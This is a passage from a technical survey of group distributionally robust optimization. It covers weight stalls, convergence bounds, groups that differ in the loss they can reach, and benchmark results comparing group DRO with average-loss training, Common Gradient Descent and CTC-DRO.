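The first term is group 2's own contribution, which always lowers its loss but shrinks as the group's weight shrinks. The second is the effect of training on group 1, which can lower or raise group 2's loss depending on the angle between the two groups' gradients.

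Suppose the two gradients are equally long. At equal weights, group 2's loss cannot rise, because even a directly opposed gradient from group 1 would only cancel group 2's gradient. When group 2's weight is 1.8%, its loss rises whenever the angle between the gradients exceeds about 91 degrees. A group can therefore improve early in training and later lose some of the gain, even though the data has not changed.

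If group 2's loss rises above group 1's, its weight starts to recover, but the weights depend on the sum of past losses, so the earlier gap has to be offset first. If group 2's loss was 0.4 lower for 1,000 steps, it has to be 0.4 higher for another 1,000 before the weights are equal again. After 10,000 steps, recovery takes another 10,000, and for most of that time the worst group has almost no weight. Weight floors and smoothing are meant to prevent this.

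### Four outcomes of raising a group's weight

Adding weight to the worst group is supposed to lower its loss. In an appendix, Słowik and Bottou examine what else can happen when the losses are not convex. They analyse a slower algorithm of their own, which trains the model on the current mixture of groups, measures each group's loss, and shifts the mixture towards the groups with high losses. In its simplest form, each round adds another copy of the worst group's data to the training set.

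Suppose that the model is at a local minimum for the current mixture and that group 1's weight then goes up slightly.

1. The model moves to a nearby minimum that is better for the new mixture but no better for the old one. The two mixtures differ only in the extra weight on group 1, so group 1's loss must have fallen. This is the intended outcome, and the only one if the losses are convex and the model moves at all.
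2. The model escapes to a minimum that is better for both mixtures, which Słowik and Bottou do not expect in practice.
3. The model stays where it is, and the algorithm keeps raising group 1's weight without any effect. Eventually it is training on group 1 alone, and group 1's loss still does not fall.
4. The model stays where it is until group 1's weight passes some threshold. The minimum then disappears, and the model jumps to a distant one.

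The third outcome matches the stall in the separate-parameter example. Once $u = 1$, group 1's gradient is zero, and increasing the group's weight leaves it at zero. If two groups start with equal weights, group 1's share of the mixture goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. Słowik and Bottou take this as a sign that the model has reached its best achievable performance on that group's data.

In this case, group 2's weight shrinks but never reaches zero, and any positive weight keeps the minimum of the mixture at $v = 2$. Group 2 would therefore reach its attainable loss if every round trained the model to convergence. But the online algorithm takes only one parameter step per weight update, and group 2's weight shrinks exponentially, so $v$ can stop short of 2.

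Słowik and Bottou illustrate the fourth outcome with their two tanh curves. They start from the equal-weights minimum at $w = 2.8$, where the first group's loss is 1.07 and the second's is −0.87. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, raising the first group's weight to about 93% slowly moves this minimum left, to a point where the losses are 1.00 and −0.34. Raising the weight slightly more removes the minimum, and the model moves to about $w = -3$, where the losses are −0.87 and 1.09. The worst loss is now the second group's, and it is higher than the worst loss before the jump. They conclude that the two goals are incompatible or that the model is too small to meet both, and they suggest a larger network.

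The third and fourth outcomes both begin with a rising weight and a loss that barely changes. If the loss is still flat as the weight approaches 100%, the third outcome is more likely, whether the group is at its floor or in a dip.

### What the convergence guarantees cover

For convex losses, there are proofs that the algorithm works, in the sense that the worst-group loss approaches its minimum. Sagawa and colleagues define the error $\varepsilon_T$ after $T$ steps as the worst-group loss of the resulting model minus the smallest worst-group loss that any permitted model could have. They prove that its expected value is at most

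$$m\sqrt{\frac{40}{T}\left(M^2 \ln m + R^2 S^2\right)}$$

The constants $R$, $S$ and $M$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the losses, respectively. With four groups and all three constants equal to 1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes at most about 153,000 steps, and reaching 0.05 takes at most about four times as many.

Later work tightened the bound. Zhang and colleagues draw an example from every group at each step, which removes the factor $m$ in front of the square root. In the same case, about 38,000 examples are enough. Soma and colleagues achieve a similar reduction with one example per step, and they prove that no algorithm can beat their best method by more than a constant factor. When they trained linear models to predict income from US census data, with six groups defined by race and gender, their algorithms converged faster than that of Sagawa and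 colleagues.

All these bounds concern only the worst-group loss. In the separate-parameter example, the error at $u = 1$ is zero whether group 2's loss is 0 or 0.6. A faster algorithm reaches a zero-error model sooner, but the bound gives no reason to expect one with a lower group 2 loss.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues sets the ratio of step sizes to $\eta_\theta/\eta_q = D^2/\ln m$, where $D$ measures the size of the region in which the parameters may lie. This ratio isn't chosen to help the better groups. With it, the earlier arithmetic for a constant gap implies that those groups' full steps, multiplied by $\eta_\theta$, add up to at most $D^2$ divided by the gap, so the further ahead the groups are, the less training they can get.

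The guarantees also apply to the parameters averaged over all training steps, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' main comparison used networks from the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The theorem assumes a convex loss, which these networks do not have, so it does not cover the models behind the method's best-known results.

### Non-convex losses and unequal curvature

For non-convex losses, most results guarantee only a stationary point, where small changes no longer noticeably improve the loss. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) analyses gradient descent on the model parameters with multiplicative updates to the group weights, for smooth group losses that also allow for uncertainty within each group. The proof uses the gradient of the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the worst-group loss, to measure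 progress. When that gradient is small, the model is close to a stationary point.

*A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* gives a different algorithm, which finds points that are nearly stationary for both the model and the adversary. Group DRO's objective is linear in the weights, and for smooth problems of that kind the number of fresh examples the algorithm needs grows as $\varepsilon^{-6}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes up to 64 times as many examples. The stalled model in the separate-parameter example meets this definition with a tolerance of zero, because with all the weight on group 1, the model's gradient is zero and the adversary cannot raise the loss by moving weight elsewhere.

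*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a much smaller model, a single artificial neuron. The paper notes that stationarity is too weak to guarantee that even one neuron learns well. Its algorithm returns parameters whose squared distance from the best ones is at most a constant times the best achievable worst-group loss, plus a small error. This bound is loosest when the worst group is noisy, which is also when a stall is most likely. The proof assumes that each group's data vary enough in every direction. This rules out the separate-parameter example, where group 1's loss does not depend on $v$.

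Groups can also differ in curvature, which is how quickly the slope of their loss changes. In the six-point example, group B's loss curves about 17 times as sharply as group A's. Gradient descent on B alone diverges if the step size is above 0.023, while descent on A alone is stable for steps of up to 0.4. A step size small enough for B therefore makes progress on A slow, so A's loss stays high for longer and A gains weight in the meantime.

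Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, remove this dependence for models that are linear in their parameters and use the squared error. They point out that the speed of ordinary gradient methods depends on the shape of the groups' data. Their method instead solves a sequence of linear systems. The number of systems does not depend on that shape and grows at most with the cube root of the number of groups, ignoring logarithmic factors. The solution's worst-group error is within a chosen percentage of the smallest possible. The separate-parameter example is a problem of this type, and even an exact solution could leave group 2 with a loss of 0.6.

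## When groups differ in the loss they can reach

In the separate-parameter example, group 2 stalls because group 1's loss cannot fall below 0.6. If both groups could reach a loss of 0, group DRO would bring them both there. How much improvement a group misses therefore depends on how far apart the groups' lowest attainable losses are. If the groups need different values of the same parameters, group DRO can make a group worse instead of just failing to improve it.

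### What training can and cannot remove

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each label. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 0.69 if it is 50%.

In their Theorem 4.2, Martinez and colleagues split a group's average cross-entropy into two parts:

$$L_g(h) = H(Y \mid X, g) + \mathbb{E}_{X \mid g}\Big[ D_{KL}\big(p(y \mid X, g) \,\|\, h(X)\big) \Big]$$

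Here $X$ denotes the input features, $Y$ the label, $h(X)$ the model's probabilities and $p(y \mid X, g)$ the true probabilities in group $g$. The first term is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the features are known. It does not depend on $h$, so training cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise.

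The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Under those assumptions, the entropy is the group's attainable loss and the divergence is its excess loss. The same kind of split holds for the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome.

Suppose two groups of patients have the same positive test result. Half of the patients in group 1 and 95% of those in group 2 have the disease. The entropies are 0.69 and 0.20. A model that sees only the test result must give everyone the same probability. Group DRO settles on 50%, because any other prediction raises group 1's loss above 0.69. Group 2's loss is then also 0.69, of which 0.49 is divergence, because the best possible prediction for group 1 is a poor one for group 2. Predicting 72.5% would raise group 1's loss by 0.11 and lower group 2's by 0.32.

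### Sources of unequal attainable loss

Wrong labels raise a group's entropy directly. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) describes a test with three groups of 450, 450 and 100 training examples, in which the researchers flipped a random 20% of the first group's labels. If the labels were otherwise perfectly predictable, the flips would raise that group's lowest attainable cross-entropy from 0 to 0.50. The model was too simple to memorise the flipped labels, so the first group's loss stayed above the others', and group DRO trained only on that group.

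Features can also be less informative for some groups. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, consider patients who have had different medical tests. Their Proposition 1 compares two groups from the same population, where group $h$ has had every test that group $g$ has had and some extra ones. If the model for $h$ is able to ignore the extra tests, then

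$$L_h^* \le L_g^*$$

The proof is that any predictor for $g$ can also be used on $h$ by ignoring the extra tests. Its loss is the same in both groups because the patients come from the same population. The best predictor for $h$ must do at least this well, and may do better by using the extra tests.

The gap between groups' attainable losses can be large. Konti and colleagues simulated patients with three possible diagnoses, drawing them all from one distribution and varying only which tests each group had. The attainable losses of the four groups were 1.01, 0.33, 0.40 and 0.15, while assigning equal probability to each diagnosis gives a loss of 1.10. They had chosen the noise in the tests to produce a wide spread. In real data, the estimated attainable losses range from 0.59 to 0.90 among groups of breast scans with different combinations of views, although the highest comes from a group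 with only 65 records. In a US health survey, the estimates range only from 0.24 to 0.28.

Feature noise can raise the loss more in one group than in another, even when the features are equally noisy for both. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) analyses a straight line fitted to features with the same random noise for everyone. The noise flattens the line, and how much this raises each group's loss depends on the groups' means, variances and sizes. Some of the difference would remain even if each group had its own line. For example, suppose the outcome equals a quantity measured with a noise variance of 1. If the quantity itself has a variance of 1 in one group and 4 in another, the lowest mean squared error a line can reach is 0.5 in the first group and 0.8 in the second.

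The third source is limited model capacity, which the theorem assumes away. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) splits error in a standard way into label noise, bias (how badly the model class fits the data) and variance (the extra error from learning on a finite sample). *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) compares these terms between groups and treats a large difference in bias as a sign that the model class is not flexible enough to fit both groups well.

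For example, let $x$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1, with $y = x$ in one group and $y = x^2$ in the other. A straight line fits the first group perfectly. The best line for the second is flat, at $y = 1/3$, with a loss of 0.089. A model that allowed curves would reduce both attainable losses to 0. (It still could not serve both groups at once without knowing which group an example came from.)

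A more flexible model reduces bias and more data reduces variance, but neither reduces noise. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* shows that if noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their expected errors without either using extra information or adding bias or variance beyond that of the ideal classifier. In practice, equalising the errors means either measuring something new about the group with the noisier data or making predictions for the other group worse.

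Finally, the groups' losses may not be on comparable scales. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in speech recognition, where each language is a group. The paper uses the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct transcript. A transcript can line up with the recording in many ways, and the probability of each alignment is a product with one factor per time step. If every factor is 0.99, the negative logarithm of the product is about 1 for 100 steps and about 10 for 1,000. Longer recordings also have more possible alignments, which add to the total probability, but usually not enough to offset the smaller products.

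Spanish had many long recordings in the data that Bartelds and colleagues used, so its loss was high and group DRO gave it a large weight, even though it was among the languages the models transcribed best. Dividing the loss by the length of the recording or transcript did not solve the problem. Languages also differ in their sounds and recording conditions, and Bartelds and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much of each language's loss is irreducible. A difference in scale is harder to correct than a difference in attainable loss, because it also multiplies the excess loss.

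### A conflict over a shared parameter

Two groups now share a single parameter $w$:

$$L_1 = 0.6 + 0.1(w-1)^2, \qquad L_2 = 0.55\,w^2$$

Their attainable losses are 0.6, at $w = 1$, and 0, at $w = 0$. Group DRO picks $w = 1$, because group 1's loss is at least 0.6 everywhere and reaches 0.6 only there. The losses at the two points are as follows:

| Parameter | Group 1 | Group 2 | Worst-group loss |
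|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 1$ (group DRO) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| $w = 0$ | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

Compared with $w = 0$, group DRO lowers group 1's loss by 0.10 and raises group 2's by 0.55. Minimising the plain average of the two losses would give $w \approx 0.15$, where the loss is 0.67 for group 1 and 0.01 for group 2.

Any move away from $w = 1$ raises group 1's loss, so stopping there is not a stall. The solution is Pareto-efficient, and it is the only minimiser of the worst-group loss. A rule for choosing among models with equal worst-group losses would therefore leave it unchanged.

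The constant 0.6 causes most of the damage. It has no effect on the gradient of either loss, but it determines which group is the worst. If we replace it with smaller numbers, group DRO chooses differently:

| Group 1's attainable loss | $w$ chosen | Group 1's excess loss | Group 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.014 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |

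As group 1's data become noisier, group 2 performs worse under group DRO, even though group 1 has less left to gain. From the first row to the last, group 1's excess loss falls by 0.05 and group 2's loss rises by 0.50.

Agarwal and Zhang prove in Proposition 1 that group DRO can behave this way, using their example of the constant group and the coin-toss group. Group DRO picks the estimate 0.6 over 0.3 because its worst-group loss is 0.26 instead of 0.29. This lowers the coin-toss group's loss by 0.03 but raises the constant group's by 0.21. The largest excess loss of any group is therefore 0.21, when it would have been 0.03 with the estimate 0.3.

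The same problem would arise if the model could give any number instead of one of two estimates. Group DRO would choose 0.5, the best estimate for the coin-toss group, and the constant group's loss would be 0.16. At 0.3, each group's loss would be only 0.04 above its own minimum.

Słowik and Bottou describe a practical case in which one group's data come from bad cameras or poor recording conditions. That group's loss is always higher because its images contain less information, so group DRO optimises for it alone. They warn that this slightly improves performance on the badly recorded group but massively worsens it on the others, which end up doing about as badly as the worst group. The argument is strongest if the model has to process sharp and blurred images the same way. If a large network can tell them apart and process them differently, the groups with good cameras are more likely to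 stop improving than to get worse.

### Harmless, wasteful and damaging gaps

If all groups have the same attainable loss, comparing raw losses is harmless. The group with the highest loss also has the highest excess loss, so group DRO works on the group with the most room to improve. Small differences in attainable loss should not matter much either. In the health survey, where the estimated attainable losses are close, Konti and colleagues trained the same network on raw losses and on excess losses and got worst-group losses of 0.547 and 0.541, respectively.

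A difference in attainable loss can also be harmless if one model is best for every group. Lemma 4.3 of Martinez and colleagues covers the case where the same features imply the same label probabilities in all groups. One model then reaches every group's minimum loss, even if some groups have higher minimums because they contain more ambiguous cases. Group DRO needs an extra condition to find that model, because when all the weight is on the worst group, training corrects the model only for features that occur in that group. If another group has features that the worst group never has, the model's predictions for those features may remain poor.

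The gap is wasteful when the groups depend on separate parameters, because the better group can then stop improving. Something similar happens in a large network if the features reveal each example's group, since the network can learn a different rule for each group. The second part of the lemma shows that all groups can then get close to their minimum losses at once, but group DRO does nothing to ensure that the better groups do.

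The simulated medical data from Konti and colleagues come close to this case, because each group has its own network for processing its tests and the groups share only the last layer. With the four groups described above, group DRO left the rarest group with an excess loss of 0.51, while the largest group, whose tests were nearly useless, was within 0.02 of its minimum loss. But the rarest group had only 100 training patients, and when each group had a separate model, the largest excess loss was still 0.44. So most of the 0.51 may come from a lack of data.

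A second simulation, in which the three groups had no tests in common, gives clearer evidence. The rarest group again had 100 patients. The largest excess loss of any group was as follows, averaged over six runs:

| Training method | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|
| Separate model for each group | 0.12 |
| Group DRO | 0.27 |
| Average-loss training | 0.29 |

The data were clearly sufficient to do better than 0.27, and group DRO barely improved on average-loss training.

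The gap is damaging when the groups need different values of the same parameters, as in the shared-parameter example. If training starts at $w = 0$, group DRO raises group 2's loss from 0 to 0.55. In the separate-parameter example, following the exact maximum never raises the better group's loss.

Group DRO can still be a good choice when groups conflict. Słowik and Bottou give an example in which group DRO raises a linear classifier's accuracy on the minority group from 58% to 82% and lowers it on the majority from 97% to 83%. Many people would accept that exchange. It is much less attractive when the worst group is already close to the lowest loss it can reach, because that group can then improve only a little.

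The gap between two groups' attainable losses also limits the harm. No group's loss can exceed the worst-group loss, so if the worst group has reached its attainable loss, another group's excess loss is at most that gap. The limit is 0.6 in both the two-parameter and one-parameter examples. The waste can be almost as large as the harm, but it is easier to deal with because removing it doesn't raise any group's loss.

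To remove the damage, someone has to decide how much each group's loss matters. If the losses measure real hardship, someone who accepts Rawls's difference principle could defend $w = 1$, since group 1 is worse off at every $w$ between 0 and 1. The defence is much weaker if group 1's loss is high because of flipped labels, since a model can then make excellent predictions for the people in that group and still have a high measured loss. Słowik and Bottou therefore think that which group losses are acceptable depends on the problem and is open to serious controversy.

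### Networks that fit all their training data

When a large network fits every training example, including those with wrong labels, every group's training loss can reach about 0. The gap between groups then appears only on new data, where group DRO cannot respond to it. The training loss falls below the entropy of the labels because the network has memorised individual examples instead of learning the true probabilities.

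This is why Sagawa and colleagues needed stronger regularisation. For the bird photographs, they either raised the penalty on large parameters from the standard 0.0001 to 1.0 or ended training early. Accuracy on the worst group changed as follows:

| Setting | Average-loss training, training images | Average-loss training, new images | Group DRO, training images | Group DRO, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
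| Standard | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

With the strong penalty, the network can no longer fit every image, so fitting one group better can mean fitting another worse. Average-loss training favours the larger groups over the rare one, and its worst-group accuracy on new images falls from 60.0% to 21.3%. Group DRO prevents this. The drop under average-loss training fits a warning in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* that regularisation can in effect increase the bias for one group.

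Regularisation also restores any difference between groups in the lowest training loss they can reach. Suppose 20% of the labels in one group of birds were flipped. A network that memorised those labels would have no higher training loss on that group than on the others. If a penalty prevented memorisation, the group's cross-entropy could not fall much below 0.50, and group DRO would concentrate on it. So the regularisation that makes group DRO effective on large networks also makes it vulnerable to noisy groups. This problem probably did not arise with the bird data because no group was especially hard to fit. With the strong penalty, group DRO classified 97.5% of the worst group's training images correctly, against 99.1% on average.

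Training loss can also understate how poorly a model serves a small group. In the group DRO network with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group of birds, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. Worst-group accuracy on the birds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they set $C$ too high, the model improved on the small groups but got worse on the large ones. Like the 0.6 in the shared-parameter example, the added term works only by changing which group counts as the worst.

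With some models, groups differ in the loss they can reach even without extra regularisation. A language model normally cannot predict every next word with certainty, because the same opening can continue in many ways, and some kinds of text are less predictable than others. Sagawa and colleagues note that trade-offs between groups arise naturally in such models.

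## What supervised learning experiments have measured

Most comparisons between group DRO and average-loss training report the average accuracy and the worst-group accuracy. When the average falls, the cause may be a stall, a trade-off between groups or overfitting, and these two numbers cannot tell them apart. More detailed results sometimes can:

| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Stall | The worst group has stopped improving, and another model of the same class does better on some group without doing worse on any |
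| Trade-off | Any further gain for one group costs another group something |
| Overfitting | A group does well on the training data but badly on new data |

### Accuracy on the standard benchmarks

In the 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO's gains on the worst group came with lower average accuracy on new data:

| Task | Average, average-loss training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, average-loss training | Worst group, group DRO |
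|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity faces | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The average fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 points.

On the bird images, the loss in average accuracy probably has little to do with group DRO ceasing to improve groups that already do well. When Sagawa and colleagues used only the strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO had higher average accuracy than ordinary training on both the test images (96.6% against 95.7%) and the training images (99.1% against 97.6%). Its average test accuracy dropped to 93.7% only when they added the adjustment for group size.

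On the sentence pairs, group DRO with early stopping raised training accuracy on the worst group from 78.6% to 83.3% and lowered the training average from 91.5% to 86.1%. The network was able to fit all the groups, since after longer training group DRO classified at least 99% of the training pairs in each group correctly. The average may therefore have dropped only because the better groups had little weight during a short run, and not because of a trade-off between groups. But the longer training also overfit, reducing worst-group accuracy on new pairs from 77.7% to 66.4%.

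Sagawa and colleagues also tested upweighting, which draws examples from every group equally often throughout training. Its worst-group accuracy was close to group DRO's on the birds (88.0%) and the faces (83.3%), but on the sentence pairs it was only 64.8%, lower than with average-loss training. They suspected that upweighting overemphasised the rare group. Group DRO reduces a group's weight once its loss is low, which seems to have helped here, although the same behaviour causes stalls.

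The linear classifier of Słowik and Bottou from the previous section shows a trade-off in its simplest form, because a single straight boundary has to classify both groups. The majority lost 14 points of accuracy and the minority gained 24, so overall accuracy falls if the majority makes up more than about 63% of the data. That fall would reflect the size of the majority and would not mean that training had missed an improvement that harmed neither group.

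### A group with wrong labels

In the noise test in *Focus on the Common Good*, by Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, group DRO trained only on the group with 20% of its labels flipped. Each example had two random features, and in all three groups the correct label depended on whether the sum of the features was positive. The test labels were all correct.

Group DRO's worst-group loss on the test data, averaged over six runs, was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for Common Gradient Descent, the method proposed in the same study. The variance of the learned parameters across runs was also much lower for Common Gradient Descent, at 0.32 compared with 1.88 for Group DRO.

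The figure of 0.35 is about what we would expect from a model that fits the noisy group as well as a linear classifier can. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the best linear classifier makes low-confidence predictions, because confident ones incur a large loss on every flipped label. A calculation from the set-up gives such a classifier a loss of about 0.36 on correctly labelled data. Most of the damage therefore comes from underconfident predictions, and the model may still classify most examples correctly.

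More confident predictions would have lowered the training loss of the two clean groups but raised that of the noisy group, so this is not a stall in the strict sense. On the test data, more confidence would have helped all three groups. By limiting the training loss on the flipped labels, Group DRO therefore gave worse test predictions even for the group that had those labels.

Piratla and colleagues repeated the test with handwritten digits and a larger network, ResNet-18. They scrambled the labels of one large group and strongly penalized large parameters. Group DRO reached 85.9% accuracy on its worst group and 86.0% on average, while Common Gradient Descent reached 88.8% and 88.9%. Group DRO's two accuracies are so close that it cannot have lowered accuracy on some groups to raise it on others.

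### Common Gradient Descent

Common Gradient Descent gives weight to the groups whose training helps all the groups together. A step of size $\eta$ down group $g$'s gradient changes the sum of all the group losses by approximately

$$-\eta \, \nabla L_g \cdot \sum_h \nabla L_h$$

The method therefore multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with this dot product, and then rescales the weights to sum to one:

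$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\big(\eta_q \, \nabla L_g \cdot \sum_h \nabla L_h\big)}{\sum_k q_k \exp\big(\eta_q \, \nabla L_k \cdot \sum_h \nabla L_h\big)}$$

The parameters then move against the weighted sum of the group gradients, as in group DRO. A group with a high loss gets little weight if training on it does not help the others.

Piratla and colleagues prove that this rule reaches a point where the gradient of the plain average of the group losses is close to zero. This rules out the stall in the separate-parameter example, where group 2's gradient is still −1.55 when group DRO stops. But the theorem does not bound the worst-group loss. In the shared-parameter example, the average loss has a near-zero gradient only at $w \approx 0.15$, where group 1's loss is 0.67 instead of 0.60.

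In their experiments they used a different rule, because the sizes of the gradients vary so much that the weights become unstable. It keeps only the angle between two gradients and takes the scale from the losses:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\big(\eta_q \sum_h \sqrt{L_g L_h}\,\cos(\nabla L_g, \nabla L_h)\big)}{\sum_k q_k \exp\big(\eta_q \sum_h \sqrt{L_k L_h}\,\cos(\nabla L_k, \nabla L_h)\big)}$$

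This change brings the stall back when the groups' gradients are at right angles to each other, as in the separate-parameter example. Every cosine is then zero except that of a group with itself, which is one, so the exponent is $\eta_q L_g$. Piratla and colleagues note that this makes the rule the same as group DRO's. The practical version can therefore protect a group only through parameters that the group shares with others.

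### Small groups and shared features

In two more tests with linear classifiers, the training labels were correct but one group was tiny. The first used three groups with slightly different rules, each rotated by 30 degrees from the one before. The middle group and one end group had 499 training examples each, and the other end group had 2. The middle group's rule is the best compromise for all three. Group DRO split its weight between the two end groups, which leads toward the same compromise but puts half the weight on two examples. Common Gradient Descent trained mostly on the middle group.

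The other test had groups of 490, 490 and 20 examples and a misleading extra feature. The feature always matched the label in one large group, matched it 60% of the time in the other, and was always its opposite in the smallest group. Both methods learned to ignore the feature. Group DRO balanced the two groups where the feature was most predictive, while Common Gradient Descent concentrated on the group where it was nearly useless.

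The worst-group losses on test data were as follows:

| Test | Group DRO | Common Gradient Descent |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated rules | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Misleading feature | 0.70 | 0.43 |

On its worst group, group DRO did no better than a model that always answered "50%", which would have a loss of 0.69. Piratla and colleagues attribute this to the weight on the smallest group, which leads the model to overfit a few examples that give only a noisy picture of the group's rule. The differences were smaller in the digit versions, where the smallest group had 200 images. Worst-group accuracy was 80.6% for group DRO and 85.0% for Common Gradient Descent with rotated digits, and 95.0% and 96.4% with misleading colours.

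These tests compare group DRO only with Common Gradient Descent. They show that group DRO can choose its groups badly, but not that average-loss training would have done better.

### Real datasets on which group DRO fell behind

Piratla and colleagues did include average-loss training in their comparison on real data. On the birds, faces and sentence pairs, group DRO again had a large advantage on the worst group. They then used four datasets from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks in which the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways:

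| Task | Measure | Average-loss training | Group DRO | Common Gradient Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue scans, new hospitals | Average accuracy | 70.3% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| Wealth from satellite images, familiar countries | Correlation, worst region | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | Correlation, worst region | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Land use from satellite images, later years | Accuracy, worst region | 32.3% | 30.8% | 32.0% |
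| Toxic comments | Accuracy, worst group | 56.0% | 70.0% | 69.1% |

Group DRO did worse than average-loss training on four of the five tasks, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On the tumour scans it was 1.9 points behind, while the standard deviation was about 7 points for both methods. On wealth prediction in familiar countries it was 0.03 behind, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The 14-point gain on toxic comments is much clearer than any of the losses.

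In three of the four cases where Group DRO did worse, the test data also came from hospitals, countries or years that were missing from the training data. Group DRO's guarantee covers only new mixtures of the training groups, so it could fail on these tests even if training had gone perfectly.

Piratla and colleagues suggest that the satellite datasets resemble their noise test. People labelled the land-use images by hand, and labelling accuracy probably varied by region. Some kinds of building are also much harder to recognise than others; Piratla and colleagues give a helipad and a police station as examples. The explanation is plausible, but the test scores alone do not confirm it. Confirming it would require each group's weight and training loss, to check whether group DRO concentrated on the regions with the worst labels.

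### Speech recognition in many languages

The strongest evidence that groups miss out on improvements comes from speech recognition. Long recordings can lead group DRO to favour a language that the model already transcribes well (see the previous section). In 2025, Bartelds and colleagues proposed replacing group DRO with CTC-DRO, which makes two changes.

The first is to the batches. Each batch contains recordings from one language, with a total length of about 50 seconds, and the algorithm adds up their losses instead of averaging them. It therefore compares languages on similar amounts of audio, whether that is a few long recordings or many short ones. Dividing each loss by the length of the recording or transcript had made matters worse. In one set of languages, group DRO's worst character error rate rose from 86.6% to 91.5% with the length of the recording and to 170.7% with the length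 of the transcript. (The rate counts wrong, missing and extra characters, so it can exceed 100%.)

The other change is to the weight update:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\big(\eta_q L_g/(q_g+\alpha)\big)}{\sum_k q_k \exp\big(\eta_q L_k/(q_k+\alpha)\big)}$$

A language that already has a large weight now gets a smaller increase for the same loss. A larger constant $\alpha$ weakens this effect, and for very large $\alpha$ the rule behaves like group DRO's. If the losses stay constant and all weights stay positive, the weights settle where $q_g + \alpha$ is proportional to $L_g$. With two groups, losses of 1.0 and 0.6 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights settle at 75% and 25%. Under group DRO, the second weight would go to zero.

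Even with smoothing, a language's weight can fall to zero. With six languages and $\alpha = 1$, the easiest language's weight eventually falls to zero if its loss stays below 86% of the average across languages. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is 38%. Bartelds and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 1, so an easy language could still reach zero weight in a long enough run.

They fine-tuned two existing speech models, MMS and XLS-R, on five sets of six languages, with one hour of training speech per language. For two of the sets they also ran a version with more data. Three of the resulting 14 comparisons show the range of outcomes:

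| Languages and model | Error rate | Average-loss training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, English, Hebrew, Japanese, Russian, Spanish; MMS | Worst language | 90.0% | 62.2% | 57.5% |
| | Average | 26.0% | 29.2% | 24.3% |
| Czech, Mandarin, Min Nan, Polish, Romanian, Spanish; MMS | Worst language | 60.8% | 86.6% | 56.8% |
| | Average | 23.4% | 30.5% | 22.9% |
| Cantonese, Croatian, English, Italian, Persian, Slovak; XLS-R, more data | Worst language | 97.2% | 102.9% | 51.4% |
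| | Average | 28.0% | 44.0% | 18.8% |

Group DRO raised the average error rate in all 14 comparisons and the worst language's error rate in seven of them. CTC-DRO lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14 and had the lowest average error rate in 13.

The averages alone could still reflect a trade-off. The results for individual languages make that unlikely in at least one set, for which the MMS error rates were as follows:

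| Language | Average-loss training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34.2% | 34.0% | 27.6% |
| Khmer | 31.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| Northern Kurdish | 12.2% | 19.1% | 12.0% |
| Tatar | 9.0% | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| Southern Ndebele | 7.4% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 2.5% | 9.8% | 2.3% |

CTC-DRO had lower error rates than group DRO on every language with the same network, so improving Korean did not require the extra errors in Southern Ndebele. With XLS-R, even training on the average loss gave lower error rates than group DRO on all six languages.

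The group weights are a possible cause. Bartelds and colleagues plotted them for other language sets and found that group DRO often put nearly all the weight on one language for long periods, leaving the rest close to zero, which is how groups stall. But the weights also swung between languages, so training had not settled into the fixed state of the separate-parameter example. Underweighted languages probably missed training that would have helped them, and the misleading losses made this worse by shifting weight to the wrong language.

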